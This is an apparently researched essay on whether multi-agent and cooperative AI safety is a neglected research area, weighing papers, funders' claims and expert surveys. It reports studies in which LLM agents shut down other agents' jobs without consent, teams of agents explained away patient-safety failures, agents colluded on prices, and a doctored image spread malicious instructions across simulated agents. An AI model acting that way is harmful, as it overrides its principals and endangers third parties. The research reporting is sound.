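# Is multi-agent and cooperative AI safety a neglected research area?

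## What multi-agent safety covers and what the claim of neglect says

Multi-agent AI safety is research on harms that arise from interactions between AI agents, including agents that are safe when used alone. An AI agent here is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking its own actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. Researchers and funders close to the subject say that too little of this research is done. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey, calls the risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) makes the same claim and adds that most safety evaluations look at models in isolation.

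The claim matters to anyone choosing a thesis topic or planning a grant programme, because an extra person or dollar usually achieves more where few others are working. But if the work already exists under another name, a newcomer may spend years repeating what economists and computer scientists have published, and a funder might do more good by connecting existing fields than by starting a new one. The choice has also become more pressing because, by Anderson's count in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, three of the most prominent recent AI safety incidents were multi-agent.

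### How safe agents can do joint harm

Suppose two researchers share one overnight budget of computing time, and each has an agent to run her jobs. Each researcher is a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Each agent can hold back, submitting only the urgent jobs, or grab, submitting everything in the queue. The table gives the value of the night's work to each researcher, in invented units.

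| | Agent B holds back | Agent B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Agent A grabs | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A earns its researcher 4 by grabbing and 3 by holding back. If B grabs, A earns 2 by grabbing and 1 by holding back. Grabbing is better for A's researcher either way, and the same goes for B's. So two loyal and competent agents end up in the bottom right cell, where each researcher gets 2, although both researchers would have preferred the top left, where each gets 3.

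Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, one example of a mixed-motive setting, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A single agent working for both researchers would avoid the dilemma by comparing totals (6 against 5 or 4). Hammond and colleagues conclude more generally that alignment, in the sense of making one system act on its principal's values and preferences, is not enough for safety once many agents interact.

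In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built a simulation close to this example. Between 4 and 16 simulated researchers each had an agent with a queue of jobs, and all shared a budget too small for everyone. When a single agent served all the researchers instead, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 64% of the best achievable value. With one agent per researcher, it reached 30% if the agents could message each other and 7% if they could not.

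The cause was only partly the one in the table. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen shut down or shrank others' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times a run, but the runs in which this happened usually scored higher than the others, and Opus 5 agents never did it. The researchers' regression linked the low scores of large teams to late starts, agents that did nothing, and above all budget spent on jobs that never finished. The unfinished jobs look like the table's bottom right cell, but the idleness does not. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams of four and eight did better than the single agent when they were given an extra agent as lead, with instructions to rank jobs by value.

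### Three kinds of failure and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by two things: whether the agents have the same objectives, and whether people want them to cooperate at all.

Miscoordination is failure between agents that share an objective, meaning that they prefer exactly the same outcomes. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not qualify. In one of the survey's own experiments, two copies of a language model had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle. Without special training, they failed in 2 of 40 simulations. One copy then learned the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Either rule works well when everybody follows it, but with one copy following each, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations.

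The survey uses "conflict" more broadly than people usually do, to mean any result in a mixed-motive setting that could be better for one party without being worse for another. Both a war and the wasted computing budget therefore count as conflict. The survey's example is GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best models of 2024 kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

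Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. Suppose the agents in the payoff table set prices at two petrol stations, where "hold back" means keeping the price high and "grab" means undercutting. The payoffs are unchanged, but the public now wants to prevent the top left cell, where both stations keep prices high, because drivers pay for it. Something like this seems to have happened in Germany. After petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude, though it is an inference from prices. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in simulated markets, lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation among the open problems. The boundary is hard to draw because nothing in the agents' own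 payoffs distinguishes the two.

Behind the three failures the survey puts seven risk factors, which can operate whatever the agents want:

- Information asymmetries: one agent holds facts that another lacks, which invites deception and failed bargains.
- Network effects: a small change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, competition and users' choices favour agents with undesirable traits.
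- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make credible promises miss joint gains, while agents that can may also make credible threats.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: networks of agents create new methods of attack and new targets.

The evidence behind these factors is uneven. Emergent agency is the only one for which the survey offers no case study, and its authors call the discussion speculative. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the survey, conceded in its February 2025 summary, *New Report*, that most of the dynamics had not yet emerged. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) keeps the survey's core idea, defining multi-agent risks as hazards that come specifically from interaction,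 some of which are absent when agents work alone.

### One principal or several

In a single-principal team, one principal runs a set of agents towards one goal. In a multi-principal setting, agents of different principals, with different interests, act in a shared environment. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for such agents, describes the practical differences. Within a team, the principal can settle any dispute by decree, and the agents can generally trust one another. Between principals, nobody has that authority, an agent may have reason to misreport, and each side needs records to check afterwards who did what.

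Teams of AI agents can behave badly even when their interests don't conflict. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same ten consulting proposals and two software projects to single agents and to teams. Each job had a built-in tension between profit and ethics. On average, the teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics. This was partly because a single agent's refusal to write a dubious proposal meant there was no proposal, while teams stopped emailing a member that refused and carried on. But most of the gap remained after excluding refusals. For Claude Opus 4.1, it shrank from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale.

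*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined why a team of agents can act less safely than a single agent. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. No program could meet both the safety goal, which was to catch nearly every case, and the cost goal. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own module, fewer agents checked how the finished system affected patients, and those that noticed a problem more often ignored it or explained it away. Naming one agent as safety lead and giving every agent a written safety specification brought the team back to the single agent's level. Both studies chose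 tasks in which safety and profit conflict, so they show that the gap can occur but provide little evidence of how often it does.

This result fits poorly with the survey by Hammond and colleagues, who thought miscoordination would tend to fade as models grew more capable, while conflict and collusion might get worse. On the sepsis task, the two least capable models lost only about 1 and 5 points by working in teams, far less than Mythos Preview. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models. There is no clear trend, but it would be rash to assume that shared goals and better models will prevent miscoordination.

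The number of principals also affects who is likely to do the research. A company whose own team of agents builds a dangerous product has a reason to fix the team, but nobody is responsible for how two companies' agents interact. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint call for proposals with Google DeepMind and other funders, the sponsors acknowledge that most present-day cases are single-principal teams, but they direct their funding to multi-principal systems. They expect market forces to solve some of the problems and leave others unsolved.

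### Where cooperative AI differs

Cooperative AI is research on helping AI systems and people achieve joint gains, whether between AIs, between AIs and people, or among people using AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the field's agenda and aimed for a precise scope, so that the term would not come to cover everything beneficial. However, a Cooperative AI Foundation employee reported finding no agreed definition in the field, in the forum post *Cooperative AI three things that confused me as a beginner*, and later added that the typical focus is on mixed-motive settings.

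The shared computing budget belongs to both fields, since the harm is a missed joint gain between agents. Dafoe and colleagues discuss a navigation app that spreads traffic so that every driver gets home sooner. This is cooperative AI, but it need not involve any harm between AI agents. Hammond and colleagues describe an attack in which a single doctored image spread malicious instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. This attack has little to do with joint gains and falls under multi-agent security, which protects networks of interacting agents against attacks that arise or spread through their interactions. Hammond and colleagues named collusion as a topic their survey added to earlier cooperative AI agendas, and the foundation's employee says the field now often includes it.

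A tally of "cooperative AI" papers will therefore take in some work that has little to do with safety and miss some that does.

### Three meanings of "neglected"

An area is neglected in the absolute sense if few people work on it. A handful of groups publishing a few papers a year would support the claim, and steady output from many unconnected groups would count against it.

The relative sense compares the area with the rest of AI safety. Hammond and colleagues use it when they write that the vast majority of safety research concerns a single AI system. The evidence would be the area's share of papers, staff or grants, compared with that of, say, research on aligning one model. A claim of neglect can be true in one sense and false in the other, because a field may grow quickly while its share shrinks if other fields grow faster.

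The third sense of neglect compares effort with the size of the problem. It matters most to a funder, but it is also the hardest to test because it requires an estimate of the harm. Serious incidents of a kind that no existing evaluation covers would support the claim, as would experts who rate the danger high and see little work on it. The claim would weaken if failures proved rare and mild, or if companies fixed them for commercial reasons. Even a very small field is not neglected in this sense if its problem is equally small or if someone else is about to solve it.

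### Little work, or work under other names

A count of safety-labelled work (work that its authors, a funder or a classifier calls AI safety) may find few papers either because little work exists or because the work exists under other labels.

Considerable evidence supports the second explanation. Dafoe and colleagues trace computational research on interacting agents back to the 1970s, through simulations, auctions, negotiation and, more recently, multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn from rewards in an environment where each agent's results depend on the others. They proposed a new name partly because, they argued, names such as "game theory" and "multi-agent AI" don't convey a social purpose. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 result showing that automated bidders can become unstable in auctions that should reward honest bids. This is a clear example of destabilising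 dynamics, but a search for "AI safety" could easily miss it.

Older work on agents does not necessarily address this problem, however. According to Hammond and colleagues, most multi-agent research until recently dealt with pure cooperation or pure competition, and most real interactions are neither. They add that, as of early 2025, methods for steering agents towards cooperation had been tried mainly on simple learning agents, with no real transfer to agents built on language models. Dafoe and colleagues denied that cooperative AI was just the sum of the existing fields. Counting papers by label cannot decide between the two explanations. That requires checking whether each result from the neighbouring fields would help prevent harm between the kinds of agents that people now deploy.

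## The case that the area is neglected, and the objections

Most people who have called multi-agent safety neglected acknowledged the older literature on interacting agents. They argued that this literature did not cover the problems advanced AI would bring, and that AI safety researchers, who did think about advanced AI, mostly studied one system at a time.

### The first texts

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for preventing ruinous conflict between very powerful AI systems. Clifton acknowledges that economists, political theorists, biologists and others have long studied cooperation and that multi-agent AI is not a new field, and cites five machine-learning papers from 2017 and 2018 as signs of growing interest. Clifton claims only that "unexplored avenues" remain. Future AI systems may make more credible promises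 and threats than people can, rewrite themselves, and model one another closely, so theories built for humans will need changes. The agenda does not estimate how many people work on these problems.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Clifton worked, went further in a preface, ranking the risks that arise from conflict "among the most important, tractable, and neglected" risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, which the organisation tries to prevent. This ranking compares conflict with other possible causes of such suffering, such as malevolence, so it does not directly show whether the area is small compared with the rest of AI safety.

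In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) sorted research that might reduce the risk of human extinction by how many human stakeholders and how many AI systems it involves. "Single/single" problems involve one person or institution and one system. "Single/multi" is roughly a single-principal team, and "multi/multi" is a multi-principal setting. They wrote that much of the technical work people cite under labels such as "AI safety" had concentrated on single/single problems.

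Critch and Krueger's main evidence is a comparison with five earlier research agendas, published between 2014 and 2018. Four of these did not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders, and the fifth touched on the subject under law and ethics. This is some evidence of neglect, but five agendas are a small sample, and agendas describe planned research, which may differ from what the field published. The comparison also looked for work on several stakeholders, not several AI systems, so an agenda full of work on teams of agents could still have been counted as not addressing the subject. Critch and Krueger's own list also leans toward single/single work, with 12 of its 29 research directions in that category and 4 in multi/multi. They explicitly declined to rank the directions.

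Dafoe and colleagues came closest to measuring neglect. They called the relevant earlier work "vast" and asked which part of it machine-learning researchers were drawing on. Using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", they sorted multi-agent papers by whether the players' interests were shared, mixed or purely opposed, then compared how different fields cited them. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on purely opposed interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

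Dafoe and colleagues explained that machine learning research has favored two-player games of pure conflict because these games are unusually easy to solve and come with guarantees about the worst case. But such games are rare. In a standard classification of 144 simple two-player games, nearly all leave the players some common interest. Dafoe and colleagues concluded that machine learning had underexplored situations where cooperation is possible.

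Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that their keywords are a rough proxy. Even in machine learning, pure conflict drew only a minority of the citations. The numbers are evidence about the balance of topics within one field, but they don't measure how much safety work anyone was doing. Dafoe and colleagues also noticed that multi-agent reinforcement learning was already turning towards cooperative games, which suggests that part of the gap was closing on its own.

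### Critch's neglect scores

The most specific statement about neglect is Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), which scores ten research areas out of ten. Critch defined neglect as the technical progress an area has made relative to how much he thinks it needs, and warned that he was not measuring "buzz". He called the scores entirely subjective and said he gave them with essentially no deference to other researchers.

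| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (theory of what agents are and how they decide) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability (making a model's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
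| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| **Multi-agent reinforcement learning** | **2** | **5** | **4** | **0** |
| Out-of-distribution robustness (reliability in unfamiliar conditions) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch judged that five of the ten areas were more neglected than multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020, and he expected it to be tied for least neglected by 2030. He thought it would keep growing because training agents against one another is a good way to make them more capable, but he did not expect it to become more "civic-minded" as it grew.

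Yet the same post is one of the main sources for the claim of neglect. Critch said that about half his motive for writing it was concern that aligning one system with one person would not be enough to keep humanity safe. These positions are consistent because he saw multi-agent reinforcement learning mostly as a tool that companies would use to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. For problems involving many people, he looked instead to computational social choice and accountability, which he scored as more neglected and far more helpful. His 4 out of 10 therefore rates a training technique, and neither side should use it as a score for multi-agent safety as a whole.

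Critch's forecast of 0 by 2030 now looks much too low for the safety of interacting agents, though it still has four years to run. Commercial use has grown as he expected, and companies now deploy teams of agents, though these are mostly built on language models. But a score of 0 would mean that progress had caught up with need, and for safety this looks far off. In June 2026 Google DeepMind wrote that the tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in the behaviour of large groups of agents did not yet exist. The poor results of separate agents in the experiment by Paliskara and colleagues also suggest that safety work is behind. Critch may still prove right about the technique, particularly since he thought the world needed little more of it.

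### The claim since 2025

The texts of 2020 were mostly about powerful AI systems that did not yet exist. Hammond and colleagues tied the claim more closely to the present by including case studies of current systems alongside the speculation. In its summary of their survey, the Cooperative AI Foundation extended their complaint about single-system research to policy discussion. The survey's main contribution is a catalogue of risks, which is evidence of how big the problem is but much weaker evidence of how many people are working on it.

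In June 2026, a joint funding call offered $10m for research on multi-agent safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, names three papers as the call's inspiration: one from Google DeepMind, one from the British government's research agency ARIA, and the Foundation's own survey by Hammond and colleagues. All three organisations are among the call's funders, so the list shows what they believe but adds no outside opinion on whether the area is neglected.

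The announcement also names earlier thinkers whose work these papers built on, starting with Marvin Minsky in 1986 and including Clifton, Critch and Krueger, and Dafoe and colleagues. In its announcement of the same call, Google DeepMind described the subject as "a new area of research", though it acknowledged that foundational frameworks exist. The two descriptions are compatible if the new part is the study of large populations of deployed agents, but someone who read only Google DeepMind's description might think researchers were starting from nothing.

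### What the arguments assume

People usually conflate several reasons for thinking the area deserves more work. Some of these reasons would hold even if thousands of researchers already worked on it.

The argument that safe agents may not be safe as a group has three premises: interaction can produce harms no agent would cause alone, these harms can be serious, and many agents will interact. Critch and Krueger give a hypothetical example of the first. One group runs a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that happens to supply it. The system picks up the algorithm and becomes impossible to stop, although neither group built anything unstoppable. In support of the third premise, they argue that whoever builds a powerful system can earn money by selling copies, and that competitors who see what it does will try to reproduce it.

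Critch also considers a million operations by AI systems, each with a small chance of causing a catastrophe. To be even 55% sure that none of them goes wrong, one must be about 99.99994% sure of each. This shows why very large numbers of agents are worrying, but the risk comes from repetition and would exist even if the agents never interacted.

These premises all concern importance. If they are all true, they imply that somebody should study interacting agents, but not that too few people do.

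The complaint that developers test models in isolation does concern neglect. Google DeepMind makes this complaint and says it spent the last decade on individual models itself. A developer is well placed to know, though the company gives no count. Someone could check the claim by counting how many published evaluations involve more than one agent. The argument also depends on isolated tests missing something important, which the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues supports. Even so, this would show only a shortage of tests, and a field with few tests can still have plenty of theory.

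In the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, the funders expect market forces to deal with some of the problems and others to "fall through the gaps", but they do not say which. Their reasoning must be that companies will fix the failures that cost them money, that some failures mostly harm other people or need several companies to act together, and that no university, government or charity is already working on those. The claim of neglect depends on the last premise, and the announcement gives no evidence for it. Whether the gaps are important is a separate question.

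Critch had made this argument in more detail in 2020. He thought robustness would never be neglected for long, because companies cannot sell products that break in unfamiliar conditions. He expected less attention to side effects that several parties cause jointly, partly because harm is easier to punish legally when one party is clearly responsible.

### Would aligned agents sort it out themselves?

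In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that if researchers learn how to make an AI system do what its principal wants, firms and governments could use such systems through their existing structures. Systems that represent individuals could take part in markets and democracies, as people do now. Many problems would remain, but Christiano thought the best responses were to improve institutions directly and to make AI better at helping with that, neither of which looked to him much like the computer science Critch was recommending. Another commenter, Koen Holtman, drew on his time at a medical equipment company, where regulators demand documentation of every development step and can block a product if the documentation is poor. He argued that regulators could demand the same of AI companies without new technical research.

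Critch replied that giving everyone a loyal and powerful assistant does not automatically make society healthier, and might speed it towards something destructive. He wanted systems designed to fit into society, by which he meant that outsiders could see what the systems were doing and judge whether it was fair. He thought problems of this kind were more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than individual systems that disobey their users.

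The study of war gives a more precise reason to doubt that loyalty is enough. Clifton uses an example from the political scientist Robert Powell, given here with invented numbers. Two countries dispute a territory worth 10 to each. The first would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 2 by fighting. On average, war is worth 4 to the first country (60% of 10, minus 2) and 2 to the second. But if both trusted a simulator in which the first country wins 60% of the runs, they could run it once and give the territory to the winner. The averages would then be 6 and 4, because neither side would lose the 2 from fighting.

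Two rational countries that agree on their odds of winning a war and can commit to a settlement should not fight, even over something they cannot divide. When they do fight, the likely reasons are that one side cannot credibly promise to respect the outcome, or that each knows something the other does not and has a motive to lie about it. Aligning an agent with its principal removes neither reason. A loyal negotiator has the same motive to bluff as the person it represents. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) also concludes that aligning several AI systems does not sufficiently address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failures between them.

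That leaves open whether advanced systems would find their own solutions. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on Critch's post, thought it possible that any sufficiently capable AI is automatically good at coordination, but saw no guarantee. The experiment by Paliskara and colleagues gives both sides some support. Separate agents did badly, but the smaller teams recovered when they had a lead agent. Having a leader is a familiar social arrangement, so this favours Christiano's view that such arrangements will carry over, at least in small groups whose members accept the leader's authority. It is weaker evidence about rival companies or states, which may not accept a common authority.

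The commenters argued more about importance than neglect. When Sammy Martin asked why anyone would put all their hopes on alignment while the alternative was "relatively neglected", Christiano replied that he was trying to understand why the alternative mattered more even before considering neglect. Rohin Shah, who also worked on alignment, thought the main disagreement was over how the two sides ranked the risks. He was much more optimistic than Critch that existing governance would cope.

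Martin's comments give a small reason to be cautious about impressions of neglect. He listed three papers and some unnamed earlier work on reinforcement-learning agents in social dilemmas, where individual incentives work against the common good, and wrote that this was "more or less it". Ten months earlier, Clifton had cited five other papers by machine-learning researchers about cooperation.

### Will companies pay for it?

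One objection is that companies will make agents that work reliably with other agents because customers will demand it, so charitable money would only pay for work that was coming anyway. Some history supports this objection. Critch and Krueger themselves mention the protocols that run the internet, which a community of engineers with no formal hierarchy agreed on by "rough consensus and running code". As a counterexample, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, in which trading algorithms that belonged to competing firms produced a sudden collapse. They do not predict which pattern AI will follow, but they argue for preparing in case it follows the bad one.

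Two cases from the payoff table clarify the funders' reply about gaps. When agents with separate principals overspend a shared computing budget, both principals lose, so both would like a solution, but neither can buy one alone. If a researcher switches to an agent that holds back while her colleague's agent still grabs, her payoff falls from 2 to 1. A company that sold only the agent that holds back would lose customers until its competitors followed. Commercial demand can still solve this through a shared standard or a rule imposed on everyone, but that is slower than improving a product.

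In the petrol station case, market demand favours software that keeps prices high, because the stations buy the software and gain from those prices. Drivers pay the higher prices but don't buy the software. The market may therefore make these agents more reliable, but it gives developers no reason to stop them from keeping prices high.

The objection still holds for single-principal teams, but it is weaker when the fix requires companies to agree with each other, and very weak when the companies profit from the harm. This gives the funders a reason to favour multi-principal systems, but it does not show that academics and regulators have neglected the problem. Competition authorities, for example, have strong reasons to care about algorithmic pricing.

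### Does the research make AI more dangerous?

Learning to cooperate makes an agent more capable, and its new skills may not benefit everyone. Critch gave this as a reason for his low opinion of multi-agent reinforcement learning. The projects he liked best taught separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since this might prevent destructive conflict between fleets of machines. But he warned that even these projects could help machines collude and leave humans out. Kosoy noted that if alignment turns out to be flawed, it might be safer for AI systems to be bad at coordinating with one another.

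Dafoe and colleagues devote a section to the problem that skills useful for cooperation can also be used to do harm. Understanding another agent helps in finding both a deal with it and its weak points. An honest agent must learn what makes a message believable if its partner has reasons to doubt it, and a liar needs the same knowledge. Commitments can back threats as well as promises.

They reply with the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller. Gains in coercive skill should also partly cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. They also see a historical pattern in which larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to states,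 have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

The hypothesis depends on these skills being widely shared. If one company's agents learn to bargain and bluff long before anyone else's do, other agents' skills won't cancel out that advantage. The historical pattern may also offer little comfort, because it doesn't ensure that humans will belong to the larger group. Dafoe and colleagues present the hypothesis as a baseline for research and suggest favouring skills that help cooperation more than coercion. One candidate is the ability to make contracts that bind all parties, rather than commitments that one agent makes alone.

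Another version of the worry is that research on reliability mostly brings release dates forward. Critch reached this view by assuming that companies release a system once it is reliable enough. Christiano thought they weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed. Suppose a company releases a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. Better reliability research might then lead it to release a system with 7 for reliability and 3 for speed instead of one with 5 for each. The research would make the released product safer in this case, which it would not do under Critch's assumption. Critch applied his reasoning to the alignment of single systems as well, so even if he is right, this is not a reason to avoid multi-agent work in particular.

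The objection also applies more strongly to some parts of the area than others. Teaching agents to negotiate clearly makes them more capable. According to Google DeepMind, much of the 2026 call is for test environments, ways of detecting dangerous group behaviour, and methods for monitoring agents already in use. This work is less likely to make agents more capable, though a good test environment can also be used to train them. In any case, whether extra work would do good is a separate question from whether the area is neglected, and the objection is only about the first.

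### Who makes the claim

People who say the area is neglected usually stand to gain if others believe them. The Cooperative AI Foundation exists to support this field. The Center on Long-Term Risk used the page that carries Clifton's agenda to invite applications from researchers. Most of Dafoe's co-authors worked at DeepMind, and its successor, Google DeepMind, has a commercial interest in agents from different companies being able to deal with one another safely. The people making this case also know each other's work well. Critch and Krueger thank Dafoe for comments on their draft, and Dafoe and colleagues thank Critch, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers.

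None of this makes them wrong. People who believe a problem is neglected tend to go and work on it, and some of what they wrote went against their own interest. Clifton said the field was not new, Dafoe and colleagues called the earlier work vast, and Critch predicted that multi-agent reinforcement learning would stop being neglected. The sceptics also had a stake. Christiano and Shah had both published on preference learning, which Critch had just rated 1 out of 10 for helpfulness.

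## What surveys of experts show

Most people who call multi-agent safety neglected work on it or fund it, so the views of a wider group are useful. Experts rated multi-agent problems alongside many others in two surveys, published in May 2025 and June 2026. In the first, specialists put every area of research on multi-agent interactions near the top of a long list. In the second, a larger and more varied panel rated multi-agent risks as serious, but not among the leading ones. Neither survey included a question about how much work was already under way.

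### A ranking of research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy ran the earlier survey between December 2024 and March 2025. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked specialists how far they agreed with two statements about each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The "importance" statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10bn in economic damage. The "tractability" statement was that an additional $10m over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" is its average importance score multiplied by its average tractability score, with a maximum of 25.

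Nine of the areas concern interacting agents or cooperation. Six are in the category "multi-agent interactions" and three are in "cooperative AI and mechanism design". Mechanism design means writing rules under which self-interested participants produce a good result. The numbers in brackets show how many people each average is based on.

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
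| **Multi-agent interactions** | | | | |
| Metrics and evaluations | 7 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Safety and emergent functionality | 11 | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |
| Transparency, information asymmetries and communication protocols | 16 | 4.00 (5) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| Collusion and emergent collective behaviour | 17 | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) | 16.83 |
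| Network effects and destabilising dynamics | 18 | 4.33 (6) | 3.83 (6) | 16.61 |
| **Cooperative AI and mechanism design** | | | | |
| Peer incentives and automated mechanism design | 56 | 3.00 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 11.25 |
| Human–AI interaction and collaboration | 57 | 3.20 (5) | 3.50 (4) | 11.20 |
| Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 64 | 2.80 (5) | 3.50 (4) | 9.80 |

The ranks are out of 76, because the researchers dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings. Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25, and a branch of deep learning theory ranked last, with 4.67.

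All six multi-agent areas therefore came in the top 18, a strong result even though all five areas of "the science of AI evaluation" also came in the top 30. O'Brien and colleagues write that the only other category with all its areas in the top 30 was tests for specific dangers such as weapons design, but their own table contradicts this, and one area in that category went unranked.

However, the six scores are not independent. Respondents first picked the categories they knew and then rated the areas within them, so all six scores probably come from the same group of about seven people. If they happen to be enthusiasts, all six scores will be higher.

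### Who answered

The way the researchers recruited respondents makes it likely that those respondents were enthusiastic about the areas. They started by inviting each example paper's first author and some co-authors, then added people they found through further reading or other experts' advice. They invited 515 people, and 53 rated at least one area. Critch was presumably invited, since he is the first author of an example paper on multi-agent safety, but the answers were anonymous, so they don't show whether he responded.

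Specialists do not always rate their own field highly. The three people who rated research on why deep learning works scored its four areas between 2 and 2.67 for importance. But a theorist may never have thought of that work as a way to prevent disasters, while people who write about the dangers of interacting agents have usually chosen the subject because they think it is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that asking everyone about their own field would spread any bias evenly. This probably helps, but it can't remove this difference between fields.

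With so few raters, the exact ranks mean little. Take multi-agent security. Seven people rated its importance, and the published average and variance fit only one set of answers: four 5s and three 4s, which average 32/7, or 4.57. Six people rated its tractability, with one 5, four 4s and one 3, which average 24/6, or 4.00. (One passage of the survey report gives 4.14, but the published promise score follows only from 4.00.) So the promise score is

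32/7 × 24/6 = 18.29,

which puts the area eighth. If the person who answered 3 had answered 5, it would have come fourth. If one of the people who answered 4 had answered 3, it would have come eleventh.

The seven raters agreed closely on multi-agent security, whose ratings had the second-lowest variance of any ranked area. But they work on similar problems and may agree because they have read the same papers.

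### What the promise score leaves out

The calculation behind the 18.29 figure does not include the number of people already working on multi-agent security.

Neglect might still affect the tractability scores indirectly, because the tractability statement is about *additional* money. Suppose one field spends $5m a year and another spends $500m. An extra $10m over two years doubles the first field's budget and adds 1% to the second's. If the two problems are equally hard, a careful rater should give the first field a higher tractability score. A high score can therefore reflect an easy problem, a small field, or both, and we can't tell which from the survey.

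Raters may not have been thinking mainly about small fields. The highest tractability score, 4.33 from three raters, went to tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. O'Brien and colleagues point out that AI companies and government institutes were already working on tests of dangerous capabilities.

They nonetheless recommend that funders pay for multi-agent testbeds, independent tests of dangerous capabilities and tools for overseeing AI systems, and describe the whole group as "undercapitalized relative to risk". They may well be right, but they did not collect figures on spending, and none of their rating questions covered it. "Undercapitalized" is their own judgement, and anyone citing the survey as evidence of neglect should not attribute that judgement to the 53 respondents.

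### Why cooperative AI came lower

Most of the gap between the two categories comes from their importance ratings, which averaged 2.8 to 3.2 for the cooperative AI areas and 4.0 to 4.57 for the multi-agent areas. The wording may explain part of this, because the statement was about preventing severe harm, while much of cooperative AI aims at joint gains.

The way the survey grouped topics under headings probably affected the rankings too. The area on transparency and information asymmetries, which came 16th, includes research on whether agents cooperate more when they can read each other's code, and one of its example papers is about the foundations of cooperative AI. The area on peer incentives, which came 56th, includes contracts and the enforcement of norms between agents. These subjects are closely related, and a funder who supports one might easily support the other, but the two areas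 ranked forty places apart, based on ratings from four or five people each.

Critch had looked to two fields for remedies, social choice theory and accountability. The area that covers social choice theory received the lowest of the nine scores, and accountability received too few ratings to be ranked. The high scores for multi-agent research therefore do not support his preferred remedies.

### A larger panel and a different question

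*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts about risks instead of research areas. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the whole group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Three rounds ran from September to November 2025. The panel's 272 members came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. Of these, 214 completed every round.

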